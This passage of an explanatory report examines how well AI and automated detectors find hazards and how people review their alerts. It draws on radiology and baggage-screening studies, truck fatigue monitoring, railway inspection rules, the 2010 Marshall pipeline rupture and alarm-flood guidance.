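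A fixed list of hazards makes the task easier still. If a photograph shows a danger outside the ten categories, overlooking it doesn't count as a miss. The test included only one fire or explosion hazard and five collapse hazards, so the overall hit rate is almost no guide to performance on either. The pipeline also requires visible evidence of unsafe behaviour, so it would presumably ignore an unguarded edge until someone goes near it. That may be acceptable for an immediate warning, but an inspector would want to know about the edge beforehand.

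*SafeBuild-Bench* (2026) covers 19 categories of hazard. It tests whether a model can correctly confirm that no hazard is present and whether it can pick the main hazard from similar alternatives. Picking from alternatives is easier than watching a whole site for anything that might go wrong.

Photographs can also understate performance. A camera has many chances to detect a hazard that lasts a minute, and video shows which way a truck is moving. A worker on site can look behind an obstacle or hear an engine. But workers on site also have a job to do, while test participants only search for hazards, so the tests could overstate or understate how well people perform. The published scores for software are probably too high, because real hazards are rare and the lists are fixed.

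### Hazards outside the assigned task

A model may also fail to mention a hazard because its instructions direct it to something else. The best evidence comes from radiology rather than industry. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave each description to four models with different instructions.

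When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8% of cases, the smaller GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. No model mentioned the dangerous finding when told to report only the nodule.

Shin found a similar effect with images. Shin gave four models chest images with an added yellow star or faint disc. When asked to count ribs, the two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. The experiment imitates a well-known study in which 83% of radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scan.

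One objection is that the models were following instructions, which is true when they were told to mention nothing but the nodule. Shin replies that people in the original experiments also missed the gorilla because of their instructions, and that the practical danger is the same. The reply is stronger when the models were asked for a detailed work-up, because that request didn't tell them to leave anything out.

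The effect varied a lot. It was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous, and one leading model reported dangers fairly consistently despite a narrow task. But a factory that instructs a model to look for people near forklifts might not be warned about an unstable stack of pallets in the same image. A test that scored only forklift encounters would not reveal the omission.

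Shin's remedy was a second, separate process with an open-ended instruction to look for anything important. In a trial with 24 scenarios, it recovered every omitted finding. A factory could do the same, but Zhou's results suggest that an open question about danger may produce many false alarms.

### People and AI together

*Leveraging ChatGPT to Aid Construction Hazard Recognition* (2023), an experiment with 42 US construction students, is the main controlled evidence for combining people with AI. Each student first searched four photographs for hazards unaided. The researchers then demonstrated ChatGPT, including its answers to questions about common construction hazards and the dangers of welding, and the students searched four new photographs with its help. They found under 35% of the hazards in the first search and over 60% in the second.

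The version of ChatGPT they used could not see the photographs, so a student had to recognise the work shown, ask about its dangers and check the answer against the scene. This division of labour is sensible because the student observed the scene and ChatGPT supplied knowledge that a beginner might lack. One student could not tell what work was being done and so got no useful help.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ChatGPT. It had no control group, and every student did the unaided search first, so practice and the lesson on common hazards may have contributed. A printed checklist might have worked nearly as well. The scoring also ignored false alarms, so copying out a long list of possible hazards could raise a student's score but not lower it. All the students agreed ChatGPT's information was trustworthy, which is a little worrying given the risk of over-trust.

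The experiment appears to have used the same photographs as the tests of workers and of AI alone, which allows a rough comparison:

| Who searched | Assistance | Share of listed hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| 287 construction workers | None | About 43% |
| Five general AI models | None | 30% on average |
| 42 construction students | None | Under 35% |
| The same 42 students | ChatGPT, in text only | Over 60% |

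People and AI together did much better than either alone, but these results come from separate studies with different people, models and procedures. No published study appears to compare all three on the same industrial hazards under the same conditions. Orooje and colleagues came close to having the material for such a comparison. They asked two safety professionals to comment on a sample of the pipeline's reports, but did not measure how many hazards the professionals would have found with or without the reports.

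A virtual-reality experiment gives some further support for assistance. Zhang and colleagues had 60 people, half workers and half postgraduate students, drive a virtual forklift and lay virtual bricks. Cues added to the scene improved their awareness of hazards, and combining the cues with explicit safety goals helped most. Because the researchers built the cues into the scene, the result indicates that good warnings can help, but it doesn't show how people perform with a detector that makes mistakes.

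*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference outside industry, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

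Confirming or dismissing an alert is a decision task, so the finding is a reason for caution about alert review, especially as detectors improve. It applies less directly to independent checking, because in most of the experiments behind it a person gave the final answer after seeing the AI's. Those experiments also used AI systems that are now old. Later construction studies have tested newer and better software, but mostly on its own. The student experiment compared students using ChatGPT only with unaided students, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found a gain when they compared assisted people with unaided people. It is unknown whether the students with ChatGPT would have outperformed a good detector working alone.

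### Railway track inspection

US railways have long argued over how far automatic detection can replace people. Much of the equipment is lasers and other sensors with fixed limits, like the gas detectors described earlier, but it raises the same question as AI, and here the regulator has had to answer it.

Federal rules have long required inspectors to look over busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Automated geometry systems, which can ride on ordinary trains, measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. Because they measure under the weight of a train, they can detect rails that spread under load but look normal to an inspector. An inspector can notice missing bolts, cracked joint bars, rotten ties, blocked drains or a tree about to fall, which geometry measurements may not reveal. Railways rely on separate ultrasonic tests to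 find cracks inside the rail.

From 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, allowed BNSF and later other large freight railways to try more automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. BNSF reported that geometry defects became less common, which is plausible because frequent measurement lets crews repair the track earlier. However, this result covers only defects that the machines measure. It can't show whether defects that only a person would notice stayed in the track for longer, which is the main concern of the track workers' union.

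In 2021 the FRA allowed BNSF to continue the arrangement on part of its network, but it later refused to extend it. A federal appeals court set that refusal aside in 2023 because the agency had not adequately explained it. In December 2025 the FRA allowed railways that use automated measurement to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to once a week. The industry had asked for a larger reduction.

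For a defect that only an inspector can see, such as a broken bolt, this change doubles the average wait until the next inspection from 1.75 days to 3.5, assuming the bolt breaks at a random moment and inspections are evenly spaced. More frequent geometry measurements would help find the broken bolt sooner only if it also distorts the track. A fall in geometry defects alone therefore doesn't show whether the exchange improves safety, which depends on how many accidents each kind of defect causes.

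## How people behave when they review alerts

The calculations for the forklift factory assumed fixed error rates for the reviewer and the patrol, but real people's error rates vary. In experiments, people dismiss true alerts after seeing many false ones, accept some alerts they would never have raised themselves, search less when the software raises no alert, and overlook hazards that rarely occur.

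### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means assuming there is no hazard when there is no alert. For example, a supervisor complies with the software by sending out a warning whenever it flags an aisle, and relies on it by reading emails until the next alert.

In theory, the decision to act on an alert depends on the share of alerts that are true, which false alarms reduce, while the decision to relax during silence depends on how often silent periods are safe, which misses reduce. In the forklift example, only 31% of alerts are true, so the reviewer has good reason to doubt each one. But 9,702 of the 9,712 silent periods (99.9%) are safe, so relying on silence is nearly always harmless, even though the other ten contain all of the software's misses.

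*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this separation with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

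Misses reduced only reliance, meaning students' trust that all was well when the alarm was silent. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. But they steered worse while it was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge.

False alarms made students slower to respond to alarms and less willing to rely on silence. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They also steered badly when the system was silent, although silence in their group always meant that nothing was wrong. They detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm at all, with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.0 against 3.0.

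Each of these alarms made only one type of error, and made it very often. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested more balanced alarms in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "present" and a green cue for "absent". Raising the accuracy of the green cue from 75% to 95% had no measurable effect on compliance with the red cue. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students showed no sign of relying on the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time.

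Noticing false alarms more easily than misses may be part of the reason, but it can't fully explain the result, because these students saw a cue in every trial and learned afterwards whether it had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves. In the factory, frequent false alarms could therefore make a supervisor slower to act on alerts but more watchful between them. The extra watching might catch a few hazards that the software misses, but it would take the supervisor away from other work.

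### Airport baggage screening

The closest well-studied analogue to industrial alert review is airport security screening. Professional screeners look at X-ray images for up to 15 seconds each, and software draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. At most airports with this software, a flagged bag goes automatically to a second officer for a search. In some countries, the screener first decides whether the alarm is worth a search, which is alert review. Screeners also independently check for guns, knives and bombs that the software hasn't flagged.

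Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners a simulated version of this job with one of three detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre involved in the study, gives the figures:

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms that screeners confirmed |
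|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those then in use | 86% | 20% | About 30% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | About 50% | 48% |
| First detector, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | About 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match because the screeners confirmed about as many alarms as were true, but they often picked the wrong ones. With the first detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which can look like a harmless lump of organic material. They found fewer of these explosives than the detector did by itself. Researchers call this dismissal of true alarms the cry-wolf effect. Workers have also dismissed true alarms before industrial accidents.

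The screeners confirmed true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random. They also dismissed most of the first detector's false alarms, and ended up sending about as many harmless bags to be searched as the screeners whose detectors raised a quarter as many false alarms.

Screeners detected between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, which had a battery, wires and a detonator, whichever detector they had, even one that flagged only 21% of the bombs. A good detector mattered much more for bare explosives, which screeners found hard to recognise without help. However, they were also most likely to dismiss the alarms for bare explosives.

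In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) made the task harder by hiding bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices. Some of the 98 professional screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
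|---|---|---|
| True alarms confirmed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms confirmed | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | About 53% | About 39% |

Confirming every alarm would have found 75% of the bombs. The screeners' sensitivity when judging alarms was about 1.3 in both conditions, a rough estimate that applies the formula given earlier to group averages. This suggests that the packed bags mainly made screeners less ready to confirm an alarm. Telling them to confirm when in doubt might therefore help them find many of the bombs they missed.

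### Wrong alerts and silence

People in the same experiment also accepted wrong alerts. Screeners who had the detector reported threats in nearly twice as many harmless images as a third group, who examined the trays without one. Psychologists call this automation bias, using a machine's advice as a substitute for one's own judgment. It can occur alongside the cry-wolf effect, since a reviewer can dismiss too many true alerts and still accept some false ones.

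Automation bias also covers hazards that people miss because the machine gave no warning. Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a machine too little. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on the two, which earlier authors had usually treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This finding applies more to a supervisor who must watch a screen and answer a telephone than to a baggage screener with a single task.

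Screeners missed 82% of the unflagged bombs in packed bags. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger attribute this to complacency, but a screener may search an unflagged bag properly and still not recognise the bomb. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each screener saw only four unflagged bombs and no group examined the packed bags without a detector. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use the more cautious term "apparent over-reliance".

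A later experiment suggests that the difficulty of recognising the bombs explains much of the earlier result. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners who looked for ordinary bombs, guns and knives. The detector again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time the screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. Even if they confirmed every flagged bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the unflagged ones. People who can recognise a hazard apparently keep looking for it even when the software doesn't flag it.

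An alert can also draw attention to the wrong place. In some of the 2025 images, the detector marked a harmless object while a knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who received such alerts had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose false alarms occurred only on harmless bags. They did worse even though the researchers had told them this could happen. In the forklift factory, a reviewer who correctly dismisses an alert about a coat on a hook may likewise overlook a person at the other end of the image.

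### Rare hazards

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

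Real baggage screening is probably harder than the experiments because threats are rarer. In the 2025 study, 24% of the images contained a bomb, gun or knife. At real checkpoints, the share is close to zero, or about 2% to 4% including the tests that airports add. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alerts to do more harm under those conditions.

As in the forklift example, alerts are also less credible when hazards are rare. According to CASRA, real or simulated explosives appear in 1% to 2% of the images at a checkpoint. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of alarms from the first detector in the table would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. Screeners in the experiment dismissed half of the true alarms for bare explosives, and they might well dismiss more if only about 5% of alarms were true.

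Reviewing alerts gives people some protection against the effects of rarity, because hazards are more common in the periods the software flags. In the forklift example, someone is in danger in 1% of all periods but in 31% of flagged periods. The patrol doesn't have this advantage. Only about 1 in 1,000 unflagged periods contains a hazard, and these are the hazards the patrol is most needed to find.

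### Knowing that the alert comes from AI

Reviewers may treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. The best recent test is a radiology study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), which used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI system read each case first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each examined every case once, which gave 1,760 double readings. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. For a random half of the cases, the second reader knew whether the first had been a person or the AI.

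Second readers corrected the AI's mistakes more often when they knew it was an AI (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). These percentages appear to be shares of all the AI's readings, not of its mistakes. For human and AI first readers combined, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

The second readers were also stricter with the AI in general. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But they also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks, roughly 8%, and none of their human colleagues'. In seven of these dismissals the reader knew that the marks came from an AI, and in six the reader didn't, so knowing probably wasn't the cause.

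The extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's weaker first readings. The AI had raised more false alarms than the radiologists. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. At the normal rate of cancer in screening, having the AI read first would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 168. The study involved only four second readers and one AI system at one threshold, and the high share of cancers may have made the readers unusually alert.

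### What improves review, and at what cost

Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight of AI. Few of the many sensible-sounding remedies for poor review have a measured effect.

The best-supported remedy in baggage screening is to search every bag the detector flags instead of letting a screener decide. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* compared screeners with no detector, screeners who reviewed a detector's alarms, and a system that sent every flagged bag to be searched. The automatic search gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also recommended this approach after their 2022 experiment.

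How practical this is depends on how many bags the detector flags. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags, but simulations suggest that checkpoints could search about 5% without extra staff. Instead of reviewing alerts, screeners would independently check the images for anything the detector had missed. For the forklift drivers, the same approach would mean more false alarms but fewer misses.

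Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the software's, so that it can't influence them. In breast screening, two radiologists usually read each case independently, and a further step settles disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. The programme found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases needed the further step. The trial shows that independent judgments are workable, but not that judging first makes a person more accurate, because it didn't include radiologists who saw the AI's opinion beforehand. Bias may also reappear later, as there is evidence that doctors who settle such disagreements give an AI's marks less weight than a radiologist's. Judging first can also affect how jurors view a reviewer who misses something, so it may matter for blame.

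Asking reviewers to judge each image before they learn the software's result would be awkward in a factory, because a reviewer who sees only flagged images already knows the result. The factory would have to mix in unflagged images, and adding one for every alert would double the reviewer's work from 288 images to 576. This method would also be too slow when a person is in a truck's path.

**Showing error rates.** Telling reviewers how often the detector is wrong is easy, but it isn't enough to stop them dismissing true alarms. The screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate and had practised on 56 images with feedback, yet they dismissed about half of the true alarms. Since everyone received this information, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The figures could even encourage dismissals if most alerts are false.

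A clear rule may help reviewers more than a statistic. Hügli and colleagues recommend explicit instructions whenever fewer than half of the alarms are true. Managers also shouldn't judge reviewers by how much they say they trust the system, because screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire in the 2022 experiment had no significant relation to their compliance or reliance.

**Inserting test hazards.** Airports project stored images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags, and have officers carry simulated threats through checkpoints. These tests make threats more frequent and let managers measure a screener's hit rate, which they can't do with real threats because there are too few. The laboratory results on rare tools suggest that more frequent targets should improve detection. But even with testing, threats appear in only 2% to 4% of images, so the gain from present levels of testing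 may be modest.

Test alerts give the reviewer more work. To make half of the alerts true in the forklift example, the factory would have to add 108 realistic test alerts to the original 288. With 10 real hazards instead of 100, it would have to add about 190 to the original 209, nearly doubling the reviewer's work. The system would also have to stop confirmed test alerts from reaching the drivers, and reviewers might learn to recognise the tests.

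**Limiting alerts.** A fixed limit on alerts per hour would spare reviewers some false alarms. The closest evidence comes from the baggage detector with the higher threshold. Screeners confirmed 48% of its alarms, compared with 28% at the lower threshold, but the detector itself found only 60% of the explosives, compared with 86%.

In the forklift example, the higher threshold cuts the software's hits from 90 to 75, so the reviewer would have to confirm 1.2 times as large a share of the true alerts to find as many hazards as before. Someone who used to confirm 58% of them, like the screeners with the trays, would have to reach 70%. That seems possible, but someone who already confirmed 90% could not make up the loss. An hourly limit has the further drawback of suppressing the most alerts at busy times such as a shift change, when people and trucks are most likely to meet.

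**Warning only people who seem unaware.** *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* (Chan, Louis and Albert, 2020) presents a helmet that senses position and head direction. It warns construction workers only if they are close to a hazard and facing away from it. In a computer simulation with one worker, an excavator and a dump truck, this removed more than 77% of the redundant alarms. Much of that reduction was built into the definition, because the researchers counted an alarm as redundant if the worker had already looked at the hazard. The helmet also gave warnings as intended in simple field scenarios, but the researchers did not measure whether workers responded better to the remaining alarms.

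The main sensor boards cost about $195 per helmet, but new misses may be the bigger drawback. A worker can face a truck without noticing it, just as most radiologists in the study described earlier failed to report a gorilla in the scan. In the simulation, looking at the hazard switched the alarm off for ten seconds, long enough for the forklift in the earlier example to travel 25 metres.

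## What human review has done in working industrial systems

Few workplaces have measured the effect of adding human review to automatic warnings. The clearest comparison comes from road haulage, where a tired driver's eyes may close for two seconds at a time.

### Fatigue monitoring in trucks

In 2017, researchers at Monash University in Australia published a comparison of three ways to use the same fatigue monitor. The study is fairly old, but Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) still relies on it to promote the company's 24-hour review centre. Seeing Machines makes the monitor and paid for the study, and one of the researchers had joined the company as a senior scientist. The data came from 342 trucks at one large Australian freight company. The trucks covered nearly 80 million kilometres over about five years.

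A dashboard camera films the driver's face in infrared light. Software trained on more than 500 drowsy drivers assesses the eyelids, pupils and head position, and raises an alert when the driver seems to be falling asleep. At the manufacturer's operations centre, a reviewer watches a three-second clip, considers the truck's speed and location, and confirms or dismisses the alert. An event counts as fatigue only if the driver's eyes stay closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

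The freight company first ran the monitor silently, then switched on a warning in the cab, and later also received reports of confirmed events. Reviewers checked the alerts in all three periods, so the counts are comparable.

| Period | What the driver received | What the employer received | Trips with a fatigue event | Events per 1,000 hours | Published reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | Nothing | 3.74% | 56 | – |
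| Warning only | A voice or tone, and a vibrating seat | Nothing | 1.3% | 17.9 | 66% |
| Warning and reports | The same | A report of each confirmed event | 0.18% | 1.3 | 94% |

The published reductions are adjusted for driving time and repeated trips by the same truck. The raw hourly rates fell slightly more, by 68% and 98%. Adding the reports cut fatigue events by 83% compared with the warning alone. The number of monitored trucks grew during the study, but the 16 trucks that ran in all three periods showed similar reductions (69% and 97%), so the change in trucks probably doesn't explain the result.

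Review never delayed the driver's warning, because the seat vibrated for every alert, including those the reviewer then dismissed. The reviewer only filtered what the employer received. In the silent period, fatigue events lasted 2.5 seconds on average, during which the truck travelled about 37 metres. A reviewer who needs three seconds just to watch the clip can't help with that event, but the employer can prevent the next one by phoning the driver, recommending a break or sending a replacement driver.

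The further 83% reduction doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed. In the last period, the employer began to receive and act on information that a person had already checked. The company never tried sending the employer unreviewed alerts, which might have worked nearly as well, or might have led dispatchers to stop telephoning drivers after too many false alarms. The researchers did not know what the company did after each report. Drivers may also have slept more before their shifts because they expected a call.

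The three periods also ran one after another, so other changes at the company could have contributed. The company already had a strong safety programme, so less careful employers may not see the same results. The researchers could not identify individual drivers, so they could not tell whether the same people became less tired or the company moved its most tired drivers to other work.

The study counted fatigue events rather than crashes, using the same camera that triggered the warnings. Some sunglasses block the camera's infrared light, and the software discards images in which it cannot follow the eyelids. A driver who has had an awkward call from the dispatcher therefore has a reason to wear such glasses, which would lower the count without reducing fatigue. There is no evidence that drivers did this. The study also did not measure what share of real fatigue events the monitor caught,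 because the reviewers saw only what the software flagged.

*Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), an earlier study of the same kind of monitoring, followed 49 trucks at three South African companies for five months. Fatigue events fell by 93%. The driver and the employer received the alarms together, so the study can't separate the effect of warning the driver from that of involving the employer, but it makes it less likely that the Australian reduction was peculiar to one company. No later study from haulage or mining appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. An immediate warning seems to help a lot, and involving the employer seems to help considerably more, but how much of that second gain depends on human review appears to be unknown.

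### The Marshall pipeline rupture

In a Canadian pipeline control room in 2010, unlike in the trucks, a person's decision could block the warning. On 25 July that year, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and the company took more than 17 hours to find out. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, reconstructs those hours from alarm records and telephone transcripts.

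Enbridge's leak-detection software compared the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it. It raised an alarm if the two differed too much over 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours, and the 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks. An analyst then judged whether the alarm was valid, but the operator had the authority to stop the line without the analyst's agreement. The software was a model of flow and pressure rather than AI, but the arrangement was close to human review of AI alerts.

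| Time | What the systems or callers reported | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | The pipe breaks during a planned shutdown; two pressure alarms and a pump-station alarm appear | The operator completes the shutdown |
| By 6:03 pm | A 5-minute leak alarm and seven more pressure alarms | The analyst blames a vapour bubble in the pipe |
| 4:04 to 5:03 am | More leak alarms, and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | They restart the line and pump for about an hour |
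| 7:20 to 7:52 am | Many more leak alarms, and still almost no pressure | They pump for another half hour |
| 10:16 am | An operator on the next shift has found the original pressure drop in the records | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look and accepts a third restart |
| 11:17 am | A gas utility worker telephones about oil in a creek | They begin closing valves within minutes |

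The analyst's explanation was reasonable at first. When oil doesn't fill a pipe, a bubble of vapour can separate it into two columns. This "column separation" also upsets the balance between oil entering and leaving, and often occurs when a line stops or starts. According to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, it had happened on Line 6B three times in the previous 12 months. The first leak alarm also cleared by itself within minutes, but only because the oil had stopped flowing. The operators took this to mean the problem was over. The next shift's operator and one of its two shift leaders said nobody had told them about the alarm.

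Column separation became much harder to defend as an explanation during the restarts. It usually occurs where the ground rises and falls, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Near the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. The operator said that either the line had drained or it was leaking. The terminal's operator also suspected a leak and told the analyst, who dismissed the idea.

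Before the second restart, a shift leader asked the analyst whether the leak alarms were valid. The analyst called them "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the main signs of column separation, low pressure and missing oil, were also what a rupture would produce. The reasoning was circular because the staff had settled on column separation and then used it to discount the alarms that pointed to a rupture.

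They also took the lack of calls as evidence that the pipeline had not ruptured. The regional manager said that nobody had telephoned and that someone would notice a rupture in such good weather. Local residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since the previous evening, but nobody had passed these reports to Enbridge.

EPA's *Enbridge consent decree response to public comments* (2017) says that Enbridge staff had misread alarms as column separation in a nearly identical spill in 1991. The company then required operators to shut down a line within ten minutes of an alarm unless they could establish that it had a cause other than a leak. At Marshall, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. One operator told the investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten minutes. The safety board called this a "culture of deviance",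 borrowing the idea from research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

The two restarts added about 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the 843,000 gallons that escaped. If an automatic trip had stopped the first restart at 4:22 am, ten minutes after its first leak alarm, and nobody had started the line again, the staff would have pumped for 18 minutes instead of 91. At a constant flow, this would have kept about 550,000 gallons out of the wetland, roughly two-thirds of the spill. The flow wasn't constant, so this is a rough estimate, but the ten-minute rule would clearly have prevented much of the damage if the staff could not have overridden it.

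Such a trip would also have stopped many intact pipelines. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told Inside Climate News that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. Even so, a 1% chance of a rupture can justify a delay. Cleaning up the Marshall spill had cost more than $767 million by 2012. If an inspection before the first restart could have avoided half of that, a 1% chance of a rupture would mean an expected avoidable loss of nearly $4 million, probably far more than the inspection would cost.

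The chance of a rupture was also well above 1% by the second restart. If an hour of pumping without a rise in pressure is, say, 50 times as likely with a rupture as without one, it raises a 1% chance to about 34%. Repeated alarms from the same software add much less evidence, since one faulty setting could cause them all. The analyst had found such a fault, the wrong pressures for a station with closed valves, but the terminal's delivery figures did not depend on that setting.

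### Who answered for the missed warning

The analyst's judgment was an important cause of the delay, but NTSB attributed the rupture and the long release to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge. An inspection had found the crack five years earlier, and the company had not repaired it. Enbridge had trained operators individually but not as teams, and it did not require analysts, shift leaders or supervisors to requalify as operators had to. The board also criticised the federal pipeline regulator for weak rules and oversight.

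The board did find fault with how the staff worked together. The analyst's job was to assess the alarm, but the analyst also proposed restarting the line with more pumping power, and the supervisor deferred to this advice, which in effect put the analyst in charge. At least five people besides the analyst discussed the problem before the utility worker called, but most of them relied on the same explanation instead of checking the evidence themselves, so their review was much less useful than five independent checks.

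The penalties were imposed on the company. EPA's *Memorandum in Support of the Unopposed Motion of the United States* (2017) asked a court to approve a settlement with Enbridge and seven affiliates that included a $61 million civil penalty for the Marshall spill. The pipeline regulator had already imposed a $3.7 million penalty. The memorandum blames Enbridge for failing to investigate the alarms properly, and Canada's National Energy Board likewise wrote that "Enbridge" had repeatedly misinterpreted them. Together, the two penalties equalled about 8% of the clean-up cost at the time of the accident report, so most of the financial loss came from the spill itself. Enbridge also agreed to spend at least $110 million on preventing spills and improving operations, according to EPA's *Enbridge Clean Water Act settlement*.

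### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

At Marshall, the staff discussed the decisive alarms at length. Operators can also miss an alarm because it is one of hundreds. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that lasted the five hours before the incident.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE's summary of the official investigation, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also describes other problems. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the operators' screens gave no overview of the process that might have exposed the contradiction. Someone had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep the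 unit running when they should have shut it down.

Most alarms in such a flood can be correct. If a valve closes unexpectedly, the level may rise on one side and the flow may fall on the other, which changes pressures and temperatures. Each of these measurements can have its own alarm. Every reading may have passed its limit, but together the alarms make it hard to see which valve to open. Better sensors would not solve this problem, and a higher hit rate could make it worse.

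Industry guidance therefore limits how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known guide is Publication 191 of EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. It first appeared in 1999, and HSE published a short sheet based on its principles in 2000. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide's two main benchmarks are that an operator should receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The guide is still in use, and EEMUA published its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

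The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines an alarm flood as a rate that the operator can't effectively manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has one minute for each. Human Factors 101 cites an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, which leaves about five seconds for each alarm and is nearly 120 times the recommended rate for steady operation.

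The alert rate at the forklift factory could easily exceed the benchmark too. If each of the 10,000 observation periods in the earlier example lasts four seconds, the software raises 288 alerts in about 11 hours, or more than four every ten minutes. The comparison is rough because confirming an image takes less work than diagnosing a problem at a refinery.

Employers can meet an alarm rate target without making the plant safer, for example by deleting alarms that operators need. HSE adds conditions that are harder to meet without improving safety. Every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to complete that response. These conditions would rule out an alarm that only records a change.

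ABB, which sells industrial control systems, says that under Publication 191 an operator cannot be held accountable for overlooking an alarm if management has failed to bring the alarm rate down to a reasonable level. This is a supplier's paraphrase of industry guidance, not a statement of law, but it fits the idea that a role has to be feasible before it is fair to blame someone for failing in it.

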